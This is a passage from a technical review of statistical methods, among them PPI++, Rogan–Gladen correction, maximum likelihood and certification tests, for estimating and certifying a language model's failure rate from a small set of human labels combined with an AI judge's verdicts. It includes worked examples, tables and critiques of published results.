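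In the worked example with 1,000 labels, by contrast, estimating the weight raises the typical half-width only from 1.02 to about 1.05 points. When Mani and colleagues applied their advance calculation to a plausible range of judge quality, PPI++ was the best method throughout the range with 50 labels, but no method was with 20. They stress that the calculation needs an assumption about the judge, and that without one no one can know which method will be best.

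### Using the same labels twice

Evaluators usually choose the weight and estimate the rate on the same labelled data, without splitting it. Mani and colleagues call this single-sample PPI++ and show that it has two defects.

The PPI++ estimate is biased in small samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, the formula for the bias simplifies to −(1−2q)/n times the best weight, where q is the judge's flag rate and n is the number of labels. When flags are rare, a labelled set with more flags than usual also tends to give a higher estimated covariance, and so a larger weight. PPI++ adjusts the estimate downwards in those samples, so the downward adjustments tend to be larger than the upward ones. The estimate is therefore too low on average, which is the more dangerous direction for a failure rate. In the worked example, the bias is only about 0.05 percentage points with 1,000 labels, but with 100 labels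 it would be about half a point, a tenth of the true rate.

Second, its confidence interval is too narrow because the usual calculation treats the estimated weight as known in advance. The estimated variance then equals the human-only variance minus the squared estimated covariance divided by n Var(J). The subtracted quantity can't be negative, so the interval will almost always be narrower than the human-only interval, even if the judge guesses at random. A narrower interval therefore isn't evidence that the judge helped.

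Mani and colleagues tested both versions on the protein-structure and galaxy data from the original PPI study, drawing 50,000 random samples for each setting. Although the protein predictions were good, with a correlation of 0.81, cross-fitted PPI++ reduced the error only with about 20 or more labels, and the single-sample version only with about 10 or more. For the galaxies, the cross-fitted version needed 12 labels and the single-sample version needed 6. Making the predictions noisier increased the number of labels needed.

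The single-sample version usually had a smaller error than the cross-fitted version because it doesn't divide the labels, but its intervals were less reliable. With 20 labels on the protein data, they contained the true value only 87% of the time, noticeably less often than the cross-fitted or human-only intervals. Cross-fitting gives up some precision in exchange for an unbiased estimate and more reliable intervals.

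### Making the weight more stable

An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing λ in advance, perhaps using human labels collected for an earlier model. The estimate is then unbiased, and the ordinary interval formula is correct for that weight. If the judge behaves differently on the new model, however, it will save fewer labels than expected.

Limiting the weight to the range from 0 to 1 is simpler still. The best weight for a yes-or-no verdict is never above 1, because it comes from a difference between two shares, so any higher estimate is noise and capping it loses nothing. The lower limit loses the gain from a judge whose verdicts tend to be the opposite of the human labels. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, note that an open-source PPI++ implementation already applies these limits. They prefer not to apply them, because the best weight for other kinds of prediction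 can lie outside the range.

Their own proposal starts from the observation that λ* is, apart from the factor 1 + n/N, the slope from an ordinary regression of the human labels on the judge's verdicts. Slopes fitted to very few data points are unstable, and statisticians often use ridge regression to shrink them towards zero. Ridge-PPI does the same for the judge's weight:

λ = Cov(Y,J) / (Var(J) + α), divided by 1 + n/N as before,

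where the evaluator chooses α by cross-validation, that is, by testing different values on held-out parts of the labelled set. Shrinking is a sensible precaution because of the shape of the variance curve. A weight at half its best value keeps three quarters of the gain, and even a weight of zero does no worse than human labels alone. A weight above twice the best value is harmful, and there is no limit to how harmful it can become.

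Eyre and Madras tested this on more than 50,000 prompts and answers from several language models, with human labels for whether the model refused to answer. They estimated refusal rates from small human-labelled sets and 1,000 answers labelled only by the judge, and repeated each experiment 350 times. For one model, PPI++ cut the average error by roughly 30% compared with human labels alone. For another, it increased the error by up to 20%, while Ridge-PPI reduced it by about 10%. The best weight was similar for the two models, but Var(J) was half as large for the one where PPI++ increased the error. Dividing by a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance, as happens with the cautious judge above.

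Sigmoid-PPI, which recalibrates the judge's output with an S-shaped curve, performed about as well as Ridge-PPI on the difficult model. Both methods helped most at around 20 labels. With more labels, Ridge-PPI became almost the same as PPI++. Sigmoid-PPI sometimes did worse than human labels alone as the labelled set approached the size of the judged-only set, but scaling the curve by 1/(1 + n/N) fixed this. Neither method can add information that isn't in the sample. For instance, if the labelled set contains no failures, the estimated covariance is zero and so is the ridge weight.

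PPI++ is also limited because it gives the judge the same weight everywhere. A judge may be reliable on requests for medical advice but flag almost any history question that mentions a weapon. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes Filtered PPI, which uses the predictions only in regions where the judge raises a flag and the true risk of failure is above average, or raises no flag and the risk is below average. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, restricting the predictions to the ideal region gives a strictly smaller variance than PPI++.

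In the example, the evaluator would ignore the judge's flags on harmless history questions and keep its verdicts on medical advice. This is still a form of PPI, predicting zero wherever the filter excludes the judge, so the estimate remains unbiased if the evaluator chooses the regions without using the labelled outputs. However, the ideal region depends on the true risk of failure for each kind of output, which the evaluator doesn't know and needs human labels to learn. A filter fitted to a handful of failures could be as unstable as the weight it is meant to improve.

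## Correcting with the judge's estimated error rates

PPI corrects the flag rate with a single number, the judge's average error. The other main approach estimates the judge's recall and false-alarm rate separately, then uses them to calculate the failure rate from the flag rate. This approach is usually less precise than PPI, but it can remain unbiased when failures are more or less common in the labelled set than in the outputs under evaluation, a difference that biases PPI.

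### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

The flag rate is q = rθ + a(1−θ), or equivalently q = a + (r−a)θ. Solving for the failure rate gives

θ = (q − a) / (r − a).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. The evaluator takes q from the judged-only set, and r and a from the labelled set.

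In the worked example, r̂ is 40/50 = 80%, â is 30/950 = 3.16%, and the judged-only flag rate is 7.2%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is therefore (7.2 − 3.16)/(80 − 3.16), or about 5.3%, compared with 5.2% from PPI and 5.0% from the human labels alone.

The formula becomes unstable as r approaches a, because it divides every sampling error by r − a. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1.3 points. For the two judges that compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, r − a was about 0.14, so the same error would move the estimate by about seven points. With 49 human labels, the standard error of r − a is also about 0.14, so about one in six such sets of labels would make r − a negative, and a higher flag rate would then lower the estimate.

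In large samples, the variance is approximately

Var(θ̂) = [ q(1−q)/N + (1−θ)² a(1−a)/n₀ + θ² r(1−r)/n₁ ] / (r−a)²,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the labelled set. The three terms come from estimating the flag rate, the false-alarm rate and the recall. In the worked example, the half-width of the 95% interval is 1.58 percentage points, which is wider than the 1.35 points from human labels alone.

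### Why the estimate is less precise than PPI

On the labelled set, the flag rate, the failure rate, r̂ and â satisfy the flag-rate equation exactly. Subtracting that equation from the one for the judged-only set gives

θ̂ = (human failure rate on the labelled set) + (judged-only flag rate − labelled-set flag rate) / (r̂ − â).

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is the weighted estimator from the previous section with λ = 1/(r̂ − â). Because r − a is at most 1, this weight is at least 1 for any judge that does better than chance. It grows as the judge gets worse, whereas the weight that minimizes the variance is at most 1 and shrinks. In the worked example, the Rogan–Gladen weight is 1.30 and the variance-minimizing weight is 0.55.

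Plain PPI uses a weight of 1, which is always at least as close to the best value as Rogan–Gladen's weight. Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI's large-sample variance is never higher than Rogan–Gladen's, and that the variances are equal only for a perfect judge. The table gives typical half-widths in percentage points for the judges from earlier sections, with 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge verdicts.

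| Judge | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 5% failures | 1.35 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| 80% recall, 5% false alarms, 1% failures | 0.62 | 1.83 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| 20% recall, 0.1% false alarms, 1% failures | 0.62 | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Weighting the judge's verdicts reduces the variance only if the weight is less than twice its best value. With a very large judged-only set, the Rogan–Gladen estimator therefore has lower variance than human labels alone only when ρ², the squared correlation between the verdicts and the human labels, is above one half. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for a judge that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures. Such a judge needs an accuracy of about 85% when half of all outputs are failures, 96% when 5% are, and 99% when 1% are.

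In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 60% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With 20 human labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased, because a ratio of noisy quantities is not centered on the true ratio. In their Chatbot Arena experiment, 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals for a win rate averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, about three times as wide as those from PPI++. The simulations did not include failure rates below 10% or judges with an accuracy above 80%, but the variance formulas give the same ranking in those cases.

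### An interval and a plan for collecting labels

Lee and colleagues compute a confidence interval from the variance formula with an adjustment for small samples. They add one flagged and one unflagged output to the labelled failures, and the same to the labelled non-failures. They also add about two of each to the judge-only verdicts and shift the center of the interval slightly. A judge that catches five out of five labelled failures then has an estimated recall of 6/7, so the interval still accounts for uncertainty about recall. In the worked example, the adjusted interval runs from 3.7% to 6.9%.

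They tested the interval in simulations of a judge with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, using 200 human labels and 1,000 judge verdicts. Over 10,000 repetitions, coverage stayed close to 95% at every failure rate, while an interval around the raw flag rate almost never contained the true value. They also estimated the win rates of six older models on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The 95% intervals covered the true rate in 95–99% of random splits and averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide. These intervals are far narrower than those in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, so the method can be usable when the judge separates the two classes well.

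An evaluator who can decide how many failures and non-failures to label can make the interval narrower. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten of each, then aiming for

n₁/n₀ ≈ q/(1−q) × √((1−r)/a).

In the worked example, this gives about one failure for every five non-failures. With 1,000 labels, the half-width is 1.53 points, compared with 1.92 for an equal split. A random sample gives 1.58, which is only slightly wider.

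The plan is difficult to carry out on fresh outputs, because the evaluator doesn't know which ones are failures until someone labels them. At a failure rate of 5%, finding about 160 failures by random sampling would take more than 3,000 labels. The plan is more practical with a stock of known failures from earlier evaluations or red-teaming, provided the judge misses those failures at the same rate as new ones.

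### When the failure rate differs between the samples

A labelled set made from such a stock will usually have a different failure rate from the judged-only set. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen corrects for this difference and PPI does not, assuming the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both sets.

Write θ_L for the failure rate where the labelled set came from. Under that assumption, the large-sample bias of an estimate with weight λ is

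(θ_L − θ) × (1 − λ(r−a)).

This bias disappears only when λ = 1/(r−a), the Rogan–Gladen weight, which also makes the estimate imprecise. The next table gives the average estimates for the judge in the worked example when 5% of the labelled outputs are failures but the true rate in the judged-only set is different.

| True failure rate | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | PPI++ (λ = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
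| 2% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 7.1% |

PPI++ is more biased than plain PPI because it relies more on the human failure rate from the labelled set. In the last row, PPI++ would underestimate the failure rate by almost a third.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the result in a simulation where the assumption about the judge held by design. They argue that the assumption is realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both samples. But using the same judge and prompt doesn't guarantee the same error rates, as Fiedler's results for one judge on two models showed. The judge's recall may also fall as a model improves, if developers fix the obvious failures first and leave the subtle ones.

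Suppose the true rate falls from 5% to 2%, and the judge catches only half of the failures. An evaluator who still uses the old recall of 80% will get an average estimate of 1.2%. If recall stays at 80% but the false-alarm rate rises by one point, the average estimate will be 3.3%. If the false-alarm rate instead falls by two points, the estimate will be negative, and the evaluator would normally report it as zero.

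Lee and colleagues suggest a weaker assumption for cases where the judge's errors depend on a known feature, such as answer length. The evaluator estimates r and a separately for short and long answers, corrects each group's failure rate, and combines the results. This handles a change in the mix of short and long answers, but every group needs enough labelled failures to estimate its recall.

### A test for certifying a model

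Feng and colleagues use the same two error rates to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a limit L. The null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, θ ≥ L, and rejecting it certifies the model. If the judge's recall is higher than its false-alarm rate, θ ≥ L is equivalent to q ≥ L′, where

L′ = a + (r−a)L.

The evaluator can therefore test the flag rate against the converted limit L′. Because L′ depends on the estimates of r and a, the test sets a lower cut-off that allows for their uncertainty:

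c = L̂′ − 1.645 √( L̂′(1−L̂′)/N + L² r̂(1−r̂)/n₁ + (1−L)² â(1−â)/n₀ ).

The evaluator certifies the model if the judged-only flag rate is below c. The factor 1.645 gives a 5% chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is exactly L.

In the worked example with a limit of 6.5%, the converted limit is 8.15%. An evaluator who knew r and a exactly would use a cut-off of 8.0% and certify the model, since its flag rate is 7.2%. Allowing for the uncertainty in r̂ and â lowers the cut-off to 7.1%, so the model is not certified. A test with the 1,000 human labels alone would certify it, because the failure rate in those labels is 5.0% and that test's cut-off is 5.2%. PPI++ would also certify it, because its 95% upper bound is about 6.0%, which is below the 6.5% limit.

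The judge made the test weaker here, and Feng and colleagues derive a condition that predicts this. With a very large judged-only set, their test is more likely than the human-only test to certify a safe model if

(r−a)² > [ L² r(1−r)/θ + (1−L)² a(1−a)/(1−θ) ] / ( θ(1−θ) ).

In the example, the left side is 0.59 and the right side is 0.88. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 3.2% to about 1.7% would satisfy the condition. When θ is close to the limit, the condition becomes ρ² > 1/2. The condition is approximate because the proof uses the true failure rate to calculate the human-only cut-off, while the actual test uses the limit. This difference makes the human-only test look somewhat stronger than it is when the model's failure rate is well below a low limit.

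Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and three public datasets, with 1,000 trials per setting. For Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), a failure meant that a small language model misclassified the text. For SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe reply from Alpaca-7B. The judges included Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

All the methods kept false certifications at about 5%. With a judge that had high recall and few false alarms, the new test certified safe models considerably more often than human labels alone. Versions of PPI usually certified them even more often, especially when the judge was poor. No practical method matched a test given the judge's true error rates, a difference Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap". Even with unlimited verdicts, a test using estimated error rates would reject some models below the limit,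 all of which would be certified if the true rates were known.

They accept the loss of power relative to PPI because their method gives r and a, which help an evaluator choose and improve a judge. These rates are worth reporting, but an evaluator using PPI++ can calculate them from the same labelled set, so they are a weak reason to use the less powerful test.

### Does the test control errors in small samples?

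Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract that the test "theoretically guarantees finite-sample Type-I error control", meaning that the chance of certifying an unsafe model stays within the stated level at any sample size. Their theorem gives a weaker guarantee, bounding that chance by 5% plus a remainder proportional to 1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀, with an unspecified constant. The remainder arises because the test's cut-off uses a normal approximation. It disappears only as the samples grow, so this is a large-sample guarantee with a rate of convergence.

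The remainder can matter when the labelled set contains few failures. Suppose a judge has 80% recall and no false alarms, the limit is 5%, and the model's true failure rate is exactly 5%. With 100 human labels, the sample will contain about five failures, and the judge will flag all of them in about 36% of samples. In those samples, r̂ is 1 and â is 0, so both uncertainty terms for the judge are zero. With 10,000 judge verdicts, the cut-off is then 4.6%. The judge's true flag rate is only 4%, so the evaluator will almost certainly certify the model. The chance of a false certification is therefore about 36% instead of the intended 5%.

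The experiments are consistent with this calculation. The simulations used a limit of 25% and 100 human labels, so a model at the limit had about 25 labelled failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate for very small labelled sets or rare failures, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases.

In one of their own examples, the test certified a classifier with a true error rate of 41%, well above the limit of 30%. Among 25 labelled outputs, the judge flagged all 8 failures and 9 of the 17 non-failures, giving estimates of 100% recall and a 53% false-alarm rate, but it flagged only 44.7% of the large sample. A flag rate has to lie between the false-alarm rate a and the recall r, so these three estimates can't all be correct, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have been −17%. One false certification is compatible with the test having a 5% error rate,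 but an evaluator who checked whether the flag rate was between â and r̂ would have noticed the problem.

The 5% figure is also an average over possible labelled sets, so an evaluator who uses the same unlucky set to certify several models can make the same mistake each time. Feng and colleagues also warn against choosing the judge on the labelled set used for the test, because the chosen judge will tend to look better than it is.

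### Maximum likelihood

Joint maximum likelihood, the approach Tenenbein took to double sampling, estimates the failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate together from both samples. If the labelled set contains n_FJ flagged failures, n_F unflagged failures, n_J flagged non-failures and n_∅ unflagged non-failures, the evaluator maximizes

n_FJ log(θr) + n_F log(θ(1−r)) + n_J log((1−θ)a) + n_∅ log((1−θ)(1−a)) + N_J log q + (N−N_J) log(1−q),

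where N_J is the number of flags in the judged-only set and q = rθ + a(1−θ). Chen and colleagues solve this numerically, but for yes-or-no verdicts there is a simple solution. The evaluator calculates the flag rate over both samples, multiplies it by the share of labelled flags that are failures, and adds the unflagged share multiplied by the failure rate among unflagged labelled outputs.

In the worked example, the combined flag rate is 7.198%, so the estimate is 0.07198 × 40/70 + 0.92802 × 10/930, or 5.1%. PPI++ gives the same estimate to one decimal place, as expected, because the two methods are equivalent in large samples. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, maximum likelihood gave slightly wider intervals than PPI++, and its coverage was closer to the stated level.

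Rogan–Gladen gives 5.3% from the same counts because it estimates r and a from the labelled set alone, so it attributes all the extra flags in the judged-only set to extra failures. Maximum likelihood allows that the labelled set may have contained unusually few false alarms, so it raises the estimated false-alarm rate from 3.16% to 3.25% and raises the estimated failure rate by less than Rogan–Gladen does. It also never gives a negative failure rate, and if the judge is uninformative, its estimate stays close to the estimate from the human labels.

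This adjustment relies on both samples having the same failure rate. An evaluator who doesn't believe that can leave the labelled set's failure rate out of the likelihood and use the labels only to estimate r and a. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimate again, as long as it falls between 0 and 1.

### Restricting the judge's error rates

Most of the uncertainty in the maximum-likelihood estimate comes from not knowing the judge's error rates. Shen and colleagues show that if an evaluator knew both rates exactly, the variance would be the human-only variance divided by 1 + (N/n)ρ². In the worked example, this would reduce the half-width from 1.02 percentage points to 0.20.

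Shen and colleagues therefore propose constrained maximum likelihood, which allows r and a to vary only within chosen ranges. If the ranges contain the true values, the estimate becomes more precise, but if they don't, it has a bias that more data will not remove. To analyse this trade-off, they consider the extreme case in which the evaluator fixes each rate at a single value. The resulting estimate has a lower mean squared error than ordinary maximum likelihood when the squared bias is smaller than the reduction in variance.

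When failures are rare, errors in the false-alarm rate affect the estimate far more than errors in recall. In the worked example, setting the false-alarm rate one percentage point too high lowers the estimated failure rate by about 1.2 points, while the same error in recall lowers it by only about 0.06. The 950 labelled non-failures already estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so if recall is correct, replacing that estimate with an assumed value helps only when the assumed value is within about 0.4 points of the truth.

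Evaluators seldom have such knowledge, so Shen and colleagues derive the ranges from the labelled set itself. They start from a flat prior on each rate, which treats all values as equally plausible, and use the labels to calculate an interval that contains the rate with 75% probability. The interval narrows as more labels are added. In the worked example, the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimates of r and a fall inside the intervals, so the constraints have no effect.

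Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only fixed values, so it doesn't explain why ranges taken from the same labels should help. The labels add no new information the second time, and shrinking the ranges to the observed values of r̂ and â would bring the estimate very close to the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which is less precise. Any benefit in small samples probably comes from the flat prior, which moves extreme estimates, such as a recall of 100%, towards the middle.

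In experiments on Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, mostly when labels were scarce. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 10% more human labels. A stratified version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates a separate failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF, the largest reductions in the experiments. The 30% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels. Part of the gain comes from using the judge's confidence, which the unstratified methods ignore.

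A lower mean squared error doesn't guarantee a valid upper bound. The constrained estimate can be biased towards a lower failure rate, and an interval that ignores the bias may contain the true value less often than it should. Feng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their certification test. Restricting r and a made the test more likely to certify safe models, particularly with fewer than 50 labels, but incorrect restrictions could increase false certifications.

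### Choosing a method

When the labelled set is a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, PPI++ or joint maximum likelihood is the better choice. Both have lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and neither requires the judge's recall and false-alarm rate to be the same as on other data. When labels are scarce, constrained maximum likelihood may give a better single estimate for purposes such as tracking changes between versions of a model, but its bias makes it unsuitable for an evaluator who needs a defensible bound.

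Rogan–Gladen is useful when the human labels come from a different set of outputs with a different failure rate, and the evaluator has good reason to think the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. The evaluator can partly check this by labelling a small random sample of the new outputs. If failures are rare, a few hundred labels will include enough non-failures to detect a large change in the false-alarm rate, but may include only two or three failures. That is far too few to detect even a halving of recall, which would roughly halve the estimated failure rate.

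## How many human labels a judge can save

The label-saving factor, τ (tau), is the variance of the human-only estimate divided by the variance of the judge-assisted estimate, with the same labelled set in both. At a factor of 1.5, 1,000 human labels and a judge give an estimate as precise as 1,500 human labels without one. Most published factors for language-model judges lie between 1 and 2, and collecting more judge verdicts raises them very little.

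### The ceiling

With the best weight on the judge, PPI++ has a label-saving factor of

τ = 1 / (1 − ρ² × N/(n+N)),

where ρ is the correlation between the human label and the judge's verdict. As N grows, N/(n+N) approaches 1, so the factor approaches a ceiling of 1/(1−ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | 10 verdicts per human label | 100 verdicts per human label | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
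| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 3.79 | 5.05 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 5.57 | 9.40 | 10.26 |

Halving the number of human labels requires a correlation of at least 0.71 between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, and cutting it by 90% requires about 0.95. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.43, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.76. The 100,000 verdicts already give a factor of 1.74, so another million would add almost nothing.

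The number of verdicts worth collecting depends on how accurate the judge is. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, ran simulations with 50 labels and found that the gain levelled off at 10 to 20 verdicts per label. With a very accurate judge, more verdicts keep improving the estimate beyond that range, as the last row of the table shows.

The ceiling exists because a human-only estimate has two sources of error, and verdicts remove only one of them. The labelled set may contain an unusual number of flagged outputs, or an unusual number of failures within the flagged or unflagged group. With enough verdicts, the evaluator knows the flag rate exactly and can correct for the first error. But the evaluator still needs human labels to estimate the share of failures among flagged outputs (57% in the worked example) and among unflagged ones (1%). The first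 error accounts for a share ρ² of the variance and the second for 1 − ρ², which are 43% and 57% in the example.

The ceiling exists because the evaluator has to learn the judge's error rates from the labelled set. If the evaluator already knew the judge's recall and false-alarm rate for this model, there would be no ceiling. In that case, the formula from Shen and colleagues in the previous section gives a factor of 1 + (N/n)ρ², which is about 44 in the worked example and grows with every additional verdict.

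### The limit of two

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it is judging can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Their argument has two steps, each with its own assumptions.

The first step shows that no cleverer formula can beat PPI++. It assumes that:

- both the human label and the verdict are yes-or-no
- the labelled set and the judged-only set are independent random samples from the same distribution
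- the estimator uses only the labels and verdicts, and not the text of the outputs
- the estimator is unbiased.

Under these assumptions, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. The limit depends on how strongly the unknown quantities, here θ, r and a, affect the probability of the data. Dorner and colleagues used computer algebra to work out the bound for θ, and it equals the variance of PPI++ with the best weight. This result holds at every sample size, whereas the efficiency result in the section on weights applies only to large samples. However, an evaluator has to estimate the best weight, so the actual saving will usually be a little smaller.

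The second step limits the correlation. Dorner and colleagues are interested in newly released models, which may well be better than any available judge, so they assume that the judge agrees with humans at least 50% of the time but no more than the evaluated model's success rate, 1 − θ. Under that assumption ρ² is at most one half, so τ is at most 2.

The assumption has a simple meaning for failure rates. If agreement is no higher than the success rate, the judge disagrees with the human at least as often as the model fails:

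a(1−θ) + (1−r)θ ≥ θ.

Subtracting (1−r)θ from both sides gives a(1−θ) ≥ rθ. This means false alarms are at least as common as caught failures, so at most half of the judge's flags are correct.

The published proof checks every point where ρ² could reach its maximum, but precision gives a shorter route. For yes-or-no data,

ρ² = (failure share among flagged outputs − failure share among unflagged outputs) × (r − a).

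If at most half of the flags are correct, the first difference is at most one half. The second is at most 1, so the product is at most one half. This bound covers any judge that does better than chance. If the verdicts tend to contradict the human labels, the requirement of at least 50% agreement keeps ρ² at or below 1/9.

A judge can approach a factor of 2 only if it catches nearly every failure, raises about one false alarm for each failure it catches, and judges a model that seldom fails. An intermediate step in the appendix of Dorner and colleagues' paper gives a tighter limit of 2(1−θ) for a model with failure rate θ, which is 1.6 for a model that fails 20% of the time.

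The limit is much lower if the model is right on every question that the judge gets right. If each question also has only two possible answers, the judge gives the same wrong answer whenever the model is wrong, so all its flags are false alarms. The flags still carry a little information, because an unflagged output is slightly more likely to be a failure than a flagged one, but the factor can't exceed 1.125.

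Dorner and colleagues motivate the assumption by comparing the abilities of two models, but the theorem uses only two rates: the judge's agreement with humans and the model's success rate. In a safety evaluation, these rates may have little to do with ability. If a model breaks a policy in 0.1% of its replies, the limit applies to every judge with between 50% and 99.9% agreement, including one that understands the policy far better than the model does. A judge to which the limit doesn't apply may not save many labels either. The judge in the worked example agrees with humans 96% of the time, against a success rate of 95%, and its factor is still below 2.

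### High agreement guarantees neither accuracy nor savings

Dorner and colleagues calculate how large the bias can be at a given agreement rate. If a judge agrees with humans 95% of the time, its flag rate is five percentage points too high when all its errors are false alarms and five points too low when all are misses, which is possible whenever the model fails at least 5% of the time. The judge can overstate one model's failure rate and understate its competitor's. At 95% agreement, a ranking by flag rate is therefore certain to be correct only when the true rates differ by more than ten points, even with unlimited verdicts. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each of them.

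In the worst case, the judge reverses the ranking. Suppose several models answer questions with two possible answers, and each model is right wherever the judge is right. Any other question a model gets right is one the judge gets wrong, so it counts as a disagreement, and the best model receives the lowest score.

A judge with much lower agreement can rank models well if its errors are unrelated to the models' errors. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct answer to 60% of questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and picked a wrong answer at random for the rest. This judge ranked the models almost perfectly.

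High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving of labels either, even if the judge's flag rate equals the true failure rate. Take a model that fails 1% of the time and a judge that flags 1% of outputs at random. The judge agrees with the human labels on about 98% of outputs and its flag rate is unbiased, but its correlation with those labels is zero and τ is 1. The evaluator doesn't know that the bias is zero and has to estimate it from the labelled set, which is as hard as estimating the failure rate directly. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

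They suggest balanced agreement as a better measure. It is the average of the judge's recall and the share of non-failures that it leaves unflagged, (r + 1 − a)/2. A judge that flags at random scores 50% however rare failures are. In terms of r − a, they prove that

4θ(1−θ)(r−a)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |r−a|.

The range of possible ceilings is often wide. In the worked example, it runs from about 1.1 to 4.3. In tests with real models, the actual ceiling was much closer to the lower end.

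### Experiments with models from 2023 and 2024

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation on existing benchmarks and calculated the ceiling from it, so their figures assume unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight. For MMLU, they again scored models against the judge's own answers. These were the ten leading models of July 2024 and some weaker ones.

The ceiling was below 2, often far below, in every case except when a leading model judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model from 2023. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the less accurate Llama 3 70B. Breaking the results down by subject made little difference. The ceiling exceeded 2 in six of the 57 subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4.

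MT-Bench is closer to how evaluators normally use judges. Experts and GPT-4 each compare the same two models' replies to a prompt. For the six models in the benchmark, the ceiling came close to 2 in some cases but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the ceiling stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest, although that leaderboard did not include models as recent as GPT-4.

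A judge that expresses uncertainty does somewhat better. Dorner and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the evaluated model's answer, instead of a simple match. The factor rose for every model. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was about 5% lower than the judge's. The researchers also extended their theorem to graded scores, using a version of agreement that treats each recalibrated score as a probability. The limit is again 2, but they proved it only for PPI++, not for every unbiased estimator.

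These models are more than two years old, and the measured correlations could be quite different today. The theorem still applies, because it concerns the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, and both have improved. The MMLU test also makes judging exactly as hard as answering, which is unfavourable to the judge. An evaluator who gives the judge a reference answer or a detailed rubric may get a much higher correlation.

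### Savings in other studies

Other researchers have found savings of similar size. Chaganty and colleagues achieved a 7–13% saving in 2018, which is a factor of about 1.1. Dorner and colleagues reviewed several later applications of PPI to language models, including work by Boyeau and colleagues and by Fisch and colleagues, and found gains that were always below 100% and rarely above 50%. Those gains correspond to factors below 2 and usually no higher than 1.5.

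In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) report a factor in the same range for product search at Amazon. They estimated the share of a search engine's top four results that were relevant, using 30 queries with human labels and 60,000 with judge verdicts. The table shows their standard errors in percentage points, the factors these imply, and the number of extra human-labelled queries that would have given the same precision.

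| Judge | Standard error | Label-saving factor | Equivalent extra queries | Judge's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 1.6 | 18 | $946 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 1.3 | 10 | $79 |
| Jina Turbo | 4.26 | 1.1 | 3 | under $5 |

At these prices, Sonnet cost about $50 for each human-labelled query it replaced, which is expensive for a query that needs only four relevance labels. With 3,000 verdicts instead of 60,000, the cost fell to about a twentieth and the standard error was 3.67, a factor of about 1.5. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), a later summary of the work, also reports a plateau at about 100 verdicts per human label.

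The factor of 1.6 is uncertain. Another table in *PRECISE* gives a standard error of 4.45 for Sonnet with 60,000 verdicts in what appears to be the same set-up, which would mean the judge saved no human labels. The paper plots results from 50 random labelled sets, and if the standard errors come from the same sets, chance alone would typically move each by about 10%.

Divekar and Majumder also used the method, with 100 human-labelled queries, to choose among two new versions of a production search system and the existing one. The ranking they obtained under their strict definition of relevance was confirmed by a live test with customers. But the human labels alone gave the same ranking, so this success is weak evidence about how many labels the judge saved.

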